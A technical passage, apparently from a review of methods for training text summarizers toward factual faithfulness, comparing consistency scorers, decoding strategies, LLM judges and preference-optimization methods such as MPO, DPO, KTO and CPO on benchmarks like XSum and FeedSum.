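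SBERTScore also averages the best match for each summary sentence, but it measures similarity instead of entailment. In *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024) used a general-purpose model to turn each sentence into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between vectors. This requires one model pass per sentence, while SummaC requires one per pair of sentences. SBERTScore scored 1,000 summaries in 67 seconds, compared with 233 for SummaC-Conv and 1,914 for a scorer that generates and answers questions about the summary. Its drawback is that sentences that contradict each other can still score as similar. A sentence about liking rainy days scored 0.72 against its negation and 0.70 against a compatible sentence about listening to music on rainy days.

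*MiniCheck* (2024) returned to made-up training data, this time written by GPT-4. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For example, "the fire started the day after the inspection" and "the inspection took place on Monday" together support "the fire started on Tuesday". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that omits one of them and so no longer supports the claim. A second method started from real documents and deleted sentences one at a time. *MiniCheck* trained a 770-million-parameter model on about 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset, to check every fact in a claim and combine evidence across sentences.

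### How often they are right

The usual test for these scorers is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark released with MiniCheck. It now combines 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. Its CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries come from older fine-tuned summarizers. Large language models wrote its summaries of interviews and meetings, so scores on those summaries are more relevant to current systems.

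The last row of the table shows *GauntletScore*, a fact-checking system from November 2026 whose average roughly matches the best published results.

| Scorer | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 65.2 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 70.4 |
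| MiniCheck (770M) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, as tested in 2024 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| GauntletScore | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 79.5 |

The average in the last row covers all 11 datasets, while the other averages cover the original ten. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck came between the 2024 rows and the last one, and Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4% for it. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this model's lead over much larger ones to careful selection of training data.

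GauntletScore is about ten points more accurate than GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail summaries but slightly less accurate on XSum. Some of the remaining errors may come from the annotators, since people often disagree about whether a document supports a claim. Even so, a scorer that is wrong on a quarter of XSum summaries will mislabel many XSum pairs.

Small scorers are popular as labelers because they are cheap. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost \$107 with GPT-4 and \$0.24 with MiniCheck. At those rates, scoring two summaries for each of XSum's roughly 204,000 training articles would cost about \$3,400 with GPT-4 and about \$8 with MiniCheck. Language models have since become cheaper, but the gap still matters to anyone scoring dozens of candidates per document.

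These accuracies depend on the threshold between pass and fail. *MiniCheck* set it at the midpoint of each scorer's range, which may be why SummaC-Conv did so badly on XSum. Labeling a pair needs no threshold, because only the order of the two scores matters. The area under the ROC curve is a better guide, since it equals the probability that a random faithful summary outscores a random unfaithful one. In Ye and colleagues' 2024 tests, SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore both scored about 0.80 on this measure for CNN/DailyMail summaries and only 0.65 for XSum.

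If that carried over to preference pairs, 35% of XSum labels would be wrong. It may not carry over exactly, because those tests compared summaries of different documents. The summaries in a preference pair share a source, which may make them easier to compare, but two candidates from one model often differ by only a word or two, which gives the scorer little basis for choosing between them.

### Where the candidates come from

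A decoding strategy turns a summarizer's next-word probabilities into text. The strategy determines how good the two summaries in a pair are and how much they differ.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, so it can miss the most probable summary. Suppose a model gives "Twelve" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Firefighters" 0.4, but the best continuation has a probability of 0.02 after "Twelve" and 0.05 after "Firefighters". Greedy decoding starts with "Twelve" and ends with a summary of probability 0.01, although the best summary starting with "Firefighters" has a probability of 0.02.

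Beam search avoids many such mistakes by keeping the $k$ most probable partial summaries at each step (Choi and colleagues used $k = 6$). It also produces several complete candidates, so the best and second best can form a pair.

Random sampling draws each word according to its probability. A temperature $\tau$ controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are unchanged. At $\tau = 5$, a word that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only about 2.5 times as likely. Because there are tens of thousands of words to choose from, the output is then mostly nonsense.

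The decoding strategies differ greatly in faithfulness. For BART, an older summarizer with 406 million parameters, Ye and colleagues measured average AlignScores on XSum (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 61.9 for the best beam output, 61.5 for the second best, 58.9 for greedy decoding and 19.2 for sampling. The ranking was the same for the newer LLaMA-3.2-3B, but its scores ranged only from 86.1 to 67.3.

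### Labels without a scorer

If beam search is reliably more faithful than sampling, the pipeline doesn't need a scorer to label preferences. Choi and colleagues took this approach in model-based preference optimization (MPO). For each document, the summarizer generates one summary by beam search and another by sampling. MPO always treats the beam search summary as chosen and the sampled one as rejected, then trains the summarizer on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

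The gains in AlignScore were mostly small. On Reddit posts, GPT-J rose from 89.2 to 91.6, Mistral-7B from 87.9 to 92.1 and LLaMA2-7B from 84.9 to 85.3. On XSum, the same three models gained between 1.3 and 2.3 points, and BART gained 4.6. LLaMA2-7B scored higher on Reddit posts, at 87.9, when it was given further SFT on reference summaries instead.

The rejected summaries seem to have helped, since Mistral-7B's AlignScore on Reddit posts fell to 84.0 when Choi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the beam outputs alone. Training on the pairs seems partly to make models write as if they were using beam search. With greedy decoding, GPT-J improved from 83.5 to 86.8, which closes more than half of the original gap to beam search.

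Comparisons of overall quality were less clear. GPT-3.5 preferred MPO's Reddit summaries to the SFT model's 59.4% of the time with beam search and 51.3% with greedy decoding. Against a model trained by DPO on human preferences, MPO won 47.3% of the time with beam search and 50.3% with greedy decoding, even though its AlignScore with beam search was 3.5 points higher. Choi and colleagues suggest that MPO's summaries may be less fluent, and they note that the model trained on human preferences used far more training pairs.

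They also asked people to compare 100 pairs of summaries from these two models. In half the pairs only MPO's summary had an AlignScore above 0.5, and in the other half only its rival's did. People chose the higher-scoring summary 69 times, which is a rough measure of how well AlignScore predicts which summary people like. It isn't a measure of faithfulness, since the raters weren't only checking facts. MPO's overall win rate of 51% means little, because the pairs were selected to favor each model equally often.

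MPO's rule holds on average but fails in many individual cases. These failures hardly matter when GPT-J samples at a temperature of 5, because the sampled summaries are nonsense and a sensible summary is nearly always better. A model may learn little about factual accuracy from such pairs, though. When Choi and colleagues reversed the labels, training GPT-J to prefer the nonsense, its AlignScore fell only from 89.2 to 87.6.

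### Two scorers and an agreement filter

In work that appeared at EMNLP in November 2025, Ye and colleagues instead wanted the two summaries to be as alike as possible, so that a difference in faithfulness would stand out from differences in style. They relied on scorers to find that difference.

Ye and colleagues paired the best beam output with either the second-best beam output or the greedy output, then scored both summaries with SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv. The two scorers use different scales, so averaging their scores would have required choosing weights. The researchers therefore recorded only which summary each scorer ranked higher, and the agreement filter compared the two rankings.

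In samples of 1,000 pairs, the filter dropped between 27.3% (GPT-J on Reddit posts) and 37.3% (LLaMA on XSum). How much this improves the labels depends on more than the number dropped. Suppose each scorer orders a share $p$ of the pairs correctly and the two differ on a share $d$. Exactly one scorer is right about each disputed pair, so both are right about a share $p - d/2$ of all pairs, and the accuracy among the pairs that remain is

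$$\frac{p - d/2}{1 - d}.$$

With $d = 0.3$, scorers that are right 80% of the time produce labels that are right 93% of the time. If scorers are right 65% of the time, as the XSum tests suggest, only 71% of the labels are right.

The disagreement rate is also weak evidence that the second case is closer to the truth. Two scorers with 65% accuracy and independent errors would differ on about 45% of pairs. The actual scorers differed on around 30%, so they either were more accurate on these pairs or made some of the same mistakes, which an agreement filter can't remove.

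SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv often disagree on whether a summary passes. In the 2024 tests, their agreement was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv caught more errors of every kind, but it passed only 29% of the correct summaries, while SBERTScore passed 52%. Ye and colleagues also found that passing a summary only when two scorers both passed it improved accuracy for several combinations. For this pair, accuracy was 77.8%, no better than either scorer alone. The filter has an advantage over this rule because it can discard the cases where the scorers disagree instead of labeling them.

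### What the training achieved

Ye and colleagues tested four models. BART and GPT-J had first gone through SFT on each dataset. LLaMA-3.2-3B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received only a prompt asking for a one-sentence summary. The table gives average AlignScores. For MPO and the filtered method, which were each run with two kinds of pair, it gives the higher of the two scores.

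| Dataset | Model | Before DPO | General human preferences | MPO | Two scorers and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | – | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| XSum | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | – | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| XSum | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | – | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
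| Reddit TL;DR | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The filtered method raised AlignScore in all eight cases. General human preferences lowered it in all three cases where Ye and colleagues could make the comparison, by as much as 11.8 points. The comparison with MPO is unfair because the MPO column uses pairs of similar summaries, and MPO was designed for dissimilar ones. BART trained with MPO on dissimilar pairs scored 66.4 on XSum, still far below 86.6.

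The gains shrink as the starting model improves. BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and ended slightly above LLaMA's starting score with less than a seventh of the parameters, which makes it attractive for anyone running a summarizer on a small budget. LLaMA gained only 2.6 points and the distilled DeepSeek model 0.7. Ye and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model learned less because the scorers rated only its final summary and not the reasoning that led to it. Judging by these results, a current model that already summarizes fairly faithfully would improve modestly at best.

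Ye and colleagues also trained every model with one scorer at a time. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset, pair type and scorer, AlignScore fell below its starting value 13 times, nearly always for LLaMA or the DeepSeek model. Training with both scorers and no filter raised AlignScore in all 16 settings. Adding the filter raised it further in 11 settings and lowered it in the other five, four of which used Reddit posts.

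The second scorer helped more consistently than the filter did. One possible reason is that a disputed pair does limited harm. If it enters training once with each label, half its labels are wrong and the best margin for it is zero, so it mainly keeps the summarizer from changing. The filter helped most for BART on XSum, where it added 8.1 points for one kind of pair and 6.2 for the other.

### How independent the test was

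The study included no human evaluation, so its main evidence is AlignScore, which closely resembles one of the labelers. Like SummaC, AlignScore rates each summary sentence by its best support in the document and averages the ratings, and both depend on models trained on NLI data. A summarizer trained to score well on SummaC-Conv would probably score well on AlignScore too, even when both are wrong.

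FactCC, the study's other measure of faithfulness, also rose in all eight cases, including from 65.7 to 83.3 for BART on XSum and from 75.1 to 77.4 for LLaMA. But SummaC-Conv learned its weights from FactCC's training examples, so this test isn't independent either. Such a link can matter a lot, as it did for Roit and colleagues, whose entailment scorer passed many summaries that people rejected.

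ChatGPT provided a more independent check by sorting the summaries into correct ones and several types of error. It found many more correct summaries after training, and mostly fewer errors involving nouns, predicates and quantities. The AlignScore gains are therefore unlikely to be only an artifact, but this check doesn't establish their size because ChatGPT's accuracy on these summaries is unknown.

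Overall quality mostly did not improve along with faithfulness. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of 500 documents from each dataset and preferred the filtered method's summaries to pre-DPO summaries 39.0% to 51.4% of the time, with only BART on XSum above 50%. The filtered method won 39.2% to 42.8% of comparisons with models trained on general human preferences. It beat MPO in every case, with win rates of 52.0% to 80.0%.

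The main criterion in the judge's prompt was coverage of the most important points, and the judge often described the winning summary as more detailed. The trained models apparently became more faithful partly by leaving things out. ROUGE-L overlap with the reference summaries also fell in all eight cases, but this is weaker evidence of a loss because many of the references are themselves unfaithful.

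### Why similar pairs need accurate labels

Ye and colleagues trained BART on XSum with three kinds of pair, which allows a direct comparison of rule-based and scored labels:

| Summary paired with the best beam output | Similarity | AlignScore with MPO's rule | AlignScore with scored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam output | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy output | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
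| Random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

BART's AlignScore before DPO was 61.9. MPO's rule worked best on the least similar pairs, and scored labels worked best on the most similar ones.

The first half of this pattern follows from how often the "beam wins" rule is correct. It is nearly always correct when the alternative is a sampled summary from BART, because those are much worse than beam outputs. Greedy outputs are only three points worse on average, so in many pairs the greedy summary must be at least as faithful as the beam summary.

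Similar pairs can be useful for training on scored labels because the two summaries have fewer unrelated differences. If "Twelve workers escaped" scores higher than "Twelve workers died", the verb is the only difference DPO can train on. If the first summary is instead paired with a garbled sentence about something else, the summarizer can reduce the loss by avoiding garbled sentences, which it would rarely have written anyway.

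Wrong labels alone don't explain why MPO fell to 36.3. Random errors, even in half the labels, should leave the summarizer about where it started. Choi and colleagues saw an even stranger collapse when they trained GPT-J on beam-greedy pairs from Reddit. AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 52.0 and ROUGE-L from 26.7 to 0.9, so the outputs shared almost no wording with the references. They attributed the collapse to the similarity of the two summaries in each pair, but BART learned well from equally similar pairs once scorers had labeled them.

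A likelier explanation is that MPO always labels the beam summary as better, so the loss keeps falling as the summarizer exaggerates whatever separates beam from greedy summaries, even if that has nothing to do with factual accuracy. Likelihood displacement could make this worse, since the two summaries share most of their words. Scored labels sometimes favor the greedy summary, so they don't consistently reward the same differences. Neither study tested this explanation.

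The evidence for similar pairs is also narrower than it looks in the table, because Ye and colleagues tried scored labels on dissimilar pairs only for BART on XSum. Across all models and datasets, the two kinds of similar pair did about equally well, each giving the higher score in four of eight cases. Ye and colleagues conclude that an average similarity of around 0.7 may be enough.

General research on preference pairs seems at first to support the opposite. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each of many chat prompts and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They then trained four models by DPO on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair.

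Training on pairs with a small gap in reward worked poorly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ over the one at $\mu + \sigma$ gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.6% on a standard chat benchmark. Replacing the rejected response with the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ raised this to 48.2%. Pairing the best response with the worst, which gave the widest gap, reached only 43.1%, although training loss fell the furthest. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to pairs that were too easy to distinguish.

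These results concern how much paired responses differ in quality, while Ye and colleagues varied how much they differ in wording. In summarization, a small difference in wording can make a large difference in quality, since changing one number can make a faithful summary false. Together, the studies favor pairs that are worded similarly but differ clearly in faithfulness, and they are evidence against using MPO's nonsense summaries as the rejected half. Xiao and colleagues used chat prompts and judged general quality, so the best gap for faithfulness could well be different.

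The agreement filter keeps a pair whenever both scorers rate the same summary higher, even if each scorer gives the two summaries almost equal scores. A scorer's preference is most likely to be due to chance in those close pairs. Requiring a minimum score difference from each scorer would be easy, but it would discard more than the 27% to 37% of pairs that the filter already removes.

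## Large language models as judges of faithfulness

Even the best scorers in the last section were wrong about roughly a quarter of XSum summaries, and an agreement filter can't remove mistakes that two scorers share. An LLM judge instead reads the whole document at once, so it can combine facts from several sentences, and its prompt can define what counts as an error. How useful its labels are depends a great deal on the prompt's instructions.

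### Three ways to ask

A judge can give one overall score, choose between two summaries, or check each sentence. After the document and the summaries, the prompts might read:

- "Rate from 1 to 5 how well the article supports this summary. Reply with the number only."
- "Which summary makes fewer claims that the article doesn't support? Reply A, B or 'no clear difference'."
- "For each numbered sentence of the summary, explain in one line whether the article supports it, then write 'supported' or 'unsupported'."

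Overall scores tend to bunch together, and two summaries with the same score can't form a preference pair. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which trained small models by GRPO on the scores of LLM judges, measures this as a tie rate. In its example, a judge gives six of eight responses a score of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. If all eight scores were equal, the group would provide no training signal, because GRPO compares each score with the group's average. An overall score also doesn't show why the judge gave it, so a 3 could mean that the summary invents a fact or only that it reads badly.

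Having the judge choose between two summaries avoids most ties but introduces order effects. In a simple model, $q$ is how strongly the judge favors summary A on its merits, and $b$ is its bias toward whichever summary comes first. The judge then picks A with probability $\sigma(q+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(q-b)$ when A comes second. With $q = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, these probabilities are 0.82 and 0.38, so the first summary usually wins. Their average is 0.60, which favors A, as $q$ does. Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders in their experiment with AI labels. Averaging doubles the number of judgments, and it recovers only the judge's own preference, which may be wrong.

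A forced choice produces a label even when the two summaries are equally faithful. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dealt with this by having GPT-4.1 choose between two summaries of a recording and discarding the pairs without a clear preference.

Checking one sentence at a time gives the judge a narrower question, and the share of supported sentences becomes the summary's score. One unsupported sentence lowers the score by 50 points in a two-sentence summary but by 10 points in a ten-sentence one, so a summarizer could raise its score by adding safe sentences. The results also vary with details of the prompt and with the judge's strictness. Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024) got better labels in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization* when they numbered the sentences from zero instead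 of one. In one of their examples, ChatGPT rejected both sentences of a football summary and GPT-4 rejected only the second.

With any of these prompts, a judge may favor its own writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used five models as both summarizers and judges, so it excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

### FeedSum

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called FeedSum and tested how the judge and its prompt affect a summarizer trained on the judge's labels. Their paper, *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, appeared at NAACL in 2025.

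FeedSum takes 2,000 documents from each of seven sources. Four contain ordinary text (CNN/DailyMail news, WikiHow how-to articles, GovReport government reports, and PubMed medical papers), and three contain dialogue (DialogSum everyday conversations, MediaSum interviews, and MeetingBank meetings). Thirteen models summarized every document: three older summarizers such as BART, seven open-weight LLMs such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, and three proprietary models, including GPT-4 Turbo. This produced 182,000 summaries. Song and colleagues then dropped documents too long for the judges and cases with unusable feedback, which left about 125,000 summaries.

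They then had the summaries judged in four ways:

1. Llama-3-8B gave each summary one overall score from 1 to 5.
2. Llama-3-70B did the same with the same prompt.
3. Llama-3-70B gave three scores from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each with its own prompt.
4. Llama-3-70B checked every sentence and every key fact, using an evaluation method called FineSurE.

FineSurE needs a list of key facts, which an LLM makes by splitting the reference summary into short single statements. The judge then does two tasks. In the first, it compares each summary sentence with the document, writes a one-sentence reason, and picks one of nine categories, such as "no error", a wrong entity, or information that the document lacks. In the second, it decides whether the summary contains each key fact and lists the sentences that do. The results give three percentages:

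- faithfulness, the share of summary sentences without a factual error
- completeness, the share of key facts that the summary covers
- conciseness, the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.

An unsupported detail in a reference can become a key fact. Summaries that repeat it then score higher on completeness, even though the sentence check should count it as an error.

When the judge gave three scores, Song and colleagues averaged them before forming pairs. The chosen summary in each pair had to score at least 4 out of 5 (or 80%), and the rejected one at least 1 point (or 20 percentage points) lower. For one radio interview about Pakistan, a summary by GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, an average of 87%. A summary by Mistral-7B scored 25%, 60% and 50%, an average of 45%, so the two formed a pair. Each of the four set-ups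 supplied 92,000 pairs.

Because the rule uses an average, it can choose the less faithful summary. A summary that scores 80% on faithfulness and 70% and 100% on the other two measures averages 83%, while one that scores 100% on faithfulness and 40% and 50% on the others averages 63%. DPO would then train the summarizer toward the summary with more errors. For faithfulness alone, such pairs are label noise, although the judge may have scored both summaries correctly.

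### How the four judges compared

Song and colleagues first compared the judges' scores with human scores on UniSumEval, a benchmark for which people checked 2,025 summaries sentence by sentence at a cost of more than \$30,000. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order. They then trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on each set of pairs and measured the faithfulness of its summaries.

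The table gives the correlation for each judge, then the faithfulness of the resulting summarizer according to three evaluators. The two automatic evaluators used FineSurE on summaries of 1,400 test documents.

| Training labels | Judge's correlation with people | Faithfulness (Llama-3-70B) | Faithfulness (GPT-4o) | Faithfulness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-3-8B) | – | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
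| 8B judge, one score | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| 70B judge, one score | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.947 |
| 70B judge, three scores | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.925 |
| 70B judge, sentences and key facts | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| None (original Llama-3-70B) | – | 0.931 | 0.925 | 0.953 |

According to all three evaluators, the small judge's labels made the summaries less faithful, and the sentence and key-fact labels worked best. Song and colleagues released the model trained on those sentence and key-fact labels as SummLlama3-8B.

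The correlations compare each judge with the average of the human scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The prompt that asks for one overall score does not list those criteria, so that judge's correlation may be lower partly because it is measuring something else. The correlations also reflect agreement on general quality, and they could be higher or lower for faithfulness alone.

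Llama-3-70B labeled the training pairs and then graded the trained summarizer with the same prompts, so its scores may overstate the improvement. It measured a gain in faithfulness of 0.067 for SummLlama3-8B, while GPT-4o, a held-out evaluator, measured 0.037. Human evaluators found a gain of 0.078, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. But they checked only 70 summaries from each model, ten per source, so small differences such as 0.947 versus 0.925 could be due to chance.

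People rated SummLlama3-8B as more faithful than the original Llama-3-70B, a model nearly ten times its size, but GPT-4o rated it less faithful and Llama-3-70B scored the two equally. SummLlama3-8B's lead in overall quality is firmer, because every evaluator gave it the higher average over the three dimensions.

Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-70B on the sentence and key-fact labels it had produced. Its faithfulness, as scored by GPT-4o, rose only from 0.925 to 0.934. The much smaller Gemma-2B went from 0.558 to 0.613 when Llama-3-70B scored it, but it still wrote nonsense when documents were long. All these results pool the seven sources, so they don't show whether training helped dialogue as much as news or reports.

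### Why scores from 1 to 5 made poor pairs

Asking the judge for three scores instead of one raised its correlation with human judgments from 0.470 to 0.589, but the summarizers trained with each method were about equally faithful. This is probably because of how the scores were distributed. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3-70B gave nearly every LLM-written summary at least a 4. The scores in a training pair had to differ by at least one point, so most pairs matched an LLM's summary with an older model's.

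With three scores, the older models, which were three of the 13 summarizers, wrote 81% of the rejected summaries and 5% of the chosen ones. DPO can reduce its loss on such pairs by moving Llama-3-8B away from BART's style, which it doesn't write in anyway. The nonsense summaries in Choi and colleagues' pairs had a similar weakness.

With the sentence and key-fact check, the older models wrote 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the chosen ones. Many more pairs compared two summaries by modern models, which were more likely to differ by an error or an omission. The usefulness of a judge's labels therefore depends on whether it can distinguish summaries of similar quality, as well as on its average agreement with people. Llama-3-70B is weak by current standards, and a stronger judge might make finer distinctions even on a five-point scale.

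### How many pairs, and which dimension

Most of the gain in faithfulness came from a small part of the data. Faithfulness, as scored by Llama-3-70B, rose from 0.864 to 0.913 with 5,000 pairs and 0.937 with 23,000, then stayed at about 0.93 with 46,000 and 92,000. Conciseness kept improving, from 0.611 with 23,000 pairs to 0.659 with all 92,000. Song and colleagues suggest about 50,000 pairs as a reasonable number, but a developer interested only in faithfulness could probably use half that.

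They also trained on two smaller datasets. About 1,000 pairs based on UniSumEval's human scores raised faithfulness to 0.874. About 5,000 pairs from SynFac-Edit, a clinical dataset in which an LLM altered good summaries, lowered it to 0.789.

When Song and colleagues built the pairs from one FineSurE score at a time, each summarizer improved most on the score it had trained on:

| Score used for the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
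|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training on faithfulness scores alone raised faithfulness by 0.011 and lowered completeness by 0.037 compared with training on the averaged scores. The mislabeled pairs that averaging can produce therefore did little harm here. Song and colleagues also averaged the weights of the three specialized models. The merged model scored 0.902, 0.608 and 0.591, lower on every dimension than the single model trained on the averaged scores.

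The completeness score for the model in the last row is 0.614 in the paper's main results, but 0.914 and 0.641 in two other tables. All three tables give the same overall average of 0.735, which is consistent only with 0.614, so the other two scores are almost certainly misprints.

### DPO compared with SFT, PPO and KTO

Researchers can also use a judge's scores to select good summaries for a model to imitate, which is simpler than DPO. Song and colleagues tried this and also trained other versions with PPO and KTO on the sentence and key-fact labels. Llama-3-70B was again the evaluator. Abstractiveness here is the average share of single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences in the summary that don't appear in the document.

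| Training of Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 |
| SFT on human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| SFT on the best summary overall | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| SFT on the most faithful summary | 0.903 | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.559 |
| PPO | 0.842 | 0.558 | 0.426 | – |
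| KTO | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 | – |

Training the summarizer to imitate the human references lowered its faithfulness by 0.09, which is further evidence that reference summaries are poor training targets. Training it to imitate the most faithful of the 13 models' summaries raised faithfulness, but by less than DPO did, and the summarizer copied more of the document's wording. Song and colleagues think SFT encourages copying because it uses only one summary per document. The comparison slightly favors DPO, which ran for 6,000 steps while SFT ran for 3,000.

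PPO made the summaries worse on all three scores. Its reward model was based on Llama-3-8B, and that model's scores had a correlation of only 0.78 with the 70B judge's. DPO used the 70B judge's labels directly. The experiment therefore mostly shows the harm done by a weak reward model, and running PPO with the 70B judge's own scores would be a fairer test. Roit and colleagues had considerable success with reinforcement learning that used an entailment scorer directly.

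KTO nearly matched DPO on the average of the three scores (0.730 against 0.735), but it made summaries less faithful while making them much more concise. Song and colleagues believe a method that judges summaries one at a time concentrates on improving whatever the model does worst, which for Llama-3-8B was conciseness. They didn't report KTO results for labels based on faithfulness alone, where this problem couldn't arise in the same way.

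DPO's advantage over SFT may also depend on the size of the model. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared the two on Qwen2.5 models, using pairs whose rejected summaries contained deliberately added errors. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a faithfulness score of 0.72 before training, 0.73 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT reached 0.84 and DPO 0.86. At 3 billion and 7 billion, the two methods tied, at 0.93 and 0.96 respectively. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 0.95, which left little room for improvement, so the tie may be due more to the test being too easy than to the size of the models.

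### Ranking several summaries at once

FeedSum has about nine usable summaries per document, and DPO uses them two at a time. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, used the same FineSurE scores to rank a whole group. They number the summaries from best to worst and write $s_k$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives the $k$-th. The main term of their loss is

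$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j>k} \max\big(0,\; s_j - s_k + \lambda\,(j-k)\big).$$

A pair of summaries adds nothing to the ranking loss once the better one's score is higher by at least $\lambda$ times their difference in rank. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best summary must score at least 0.1 higher than the second and 0.3 higher than the fourth. DPO, in contrast, keeps rewarding a wider margin. The ranking loss also needs no reference model, which saves memory and computing time, and averaging the score over tokens keeps length from dominating it.

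Like DPO, this term depends only on differences in likelihood, so training could make every summary in the group less likely. Liu and colleagues add terms that compare the model's own new summaries with the best one in the group. They ranked summaries by completeness and conciseness, because existing models already did reasonably well on faithfulness, and they report that faithfulness stayed about the same. The same method could rank summaries by a faithfulness score instead, but they didn't test this.

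### Labeling sentences: the LESSON dataset

FineSurE checks each sentence separately, but FeedSum combines each summary's results into one score, and DPO uses only which summary scored higher. Feng and colleagues had earlier tried to keep the sentence labels in training.

The LESSON dataset contains 10,280 summaries of articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, written by about a dozen language models, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then listed the sentences in each summary that the article didn't support. Of the summaries, 4,007 contain at least one sentence marked as unfaithful.

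To test the labels, people checked 160 of the summaries. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each had a balanced accuracy below 70%. When Feng and colleagues counted a sentence as unfaithful if either model marked it, accuracy rose to 76.7%. The best older metric, which generates and answers questions about the summary, reached 64.2%, and the versions of SummaC scored between 51% and 60%. With a sample of 160, the margin of error is around 7 points, so the judges' lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

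Combining judges this way helps when each one misses more errors than it wrongly reports. Suppose each judge catches 55% of the unfaithful summaries and passes 80% of the faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. If their mistakes are independent, the two together catch 80% of the unfaithful summaries and pass 64% of the faithful ones, which raises balanced accuracy to 72%. Feng and colleagues accepted the additional false alarms because they wanted strict training labels. Ye and colleagues' agreement filter would instead have discarded the summaries on which the judges disagreed.

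### Training with two opposed instructions

Feng and colleagues' contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which is unrelated to the machine translation method of the same name, doesn't need pairs. It trains the model to follow two instructions: $I_C$ asks for a summary consistent with the article, and $I_I$ asks for an inconsistent one. The model thereby learns to separate faithful writing from invention. Users would give it only $I_C$.

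If every sentence in a summary is faithful, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \Big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I_C) + \alpha \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I_I)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, the incentive, raises the probability of the summary's words under the request for consistency. The second, the penalty, lowers their probability under the request for inconsistency. If the summary contains an unfaithful sentence, the two instructions swap places and the sum covers only the words in unfaithful sentences. Feng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so the incentive dominates.

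The trained model learned the distinction between consistent and inconsistent summaries. For example, one article reported that Tokyo would spend \$8 billion on its Olympic stadiums. When asked for an inconsistent summary, the model wrote that Japan had already spent the money, which is the kind of subtle error language models make by accident.

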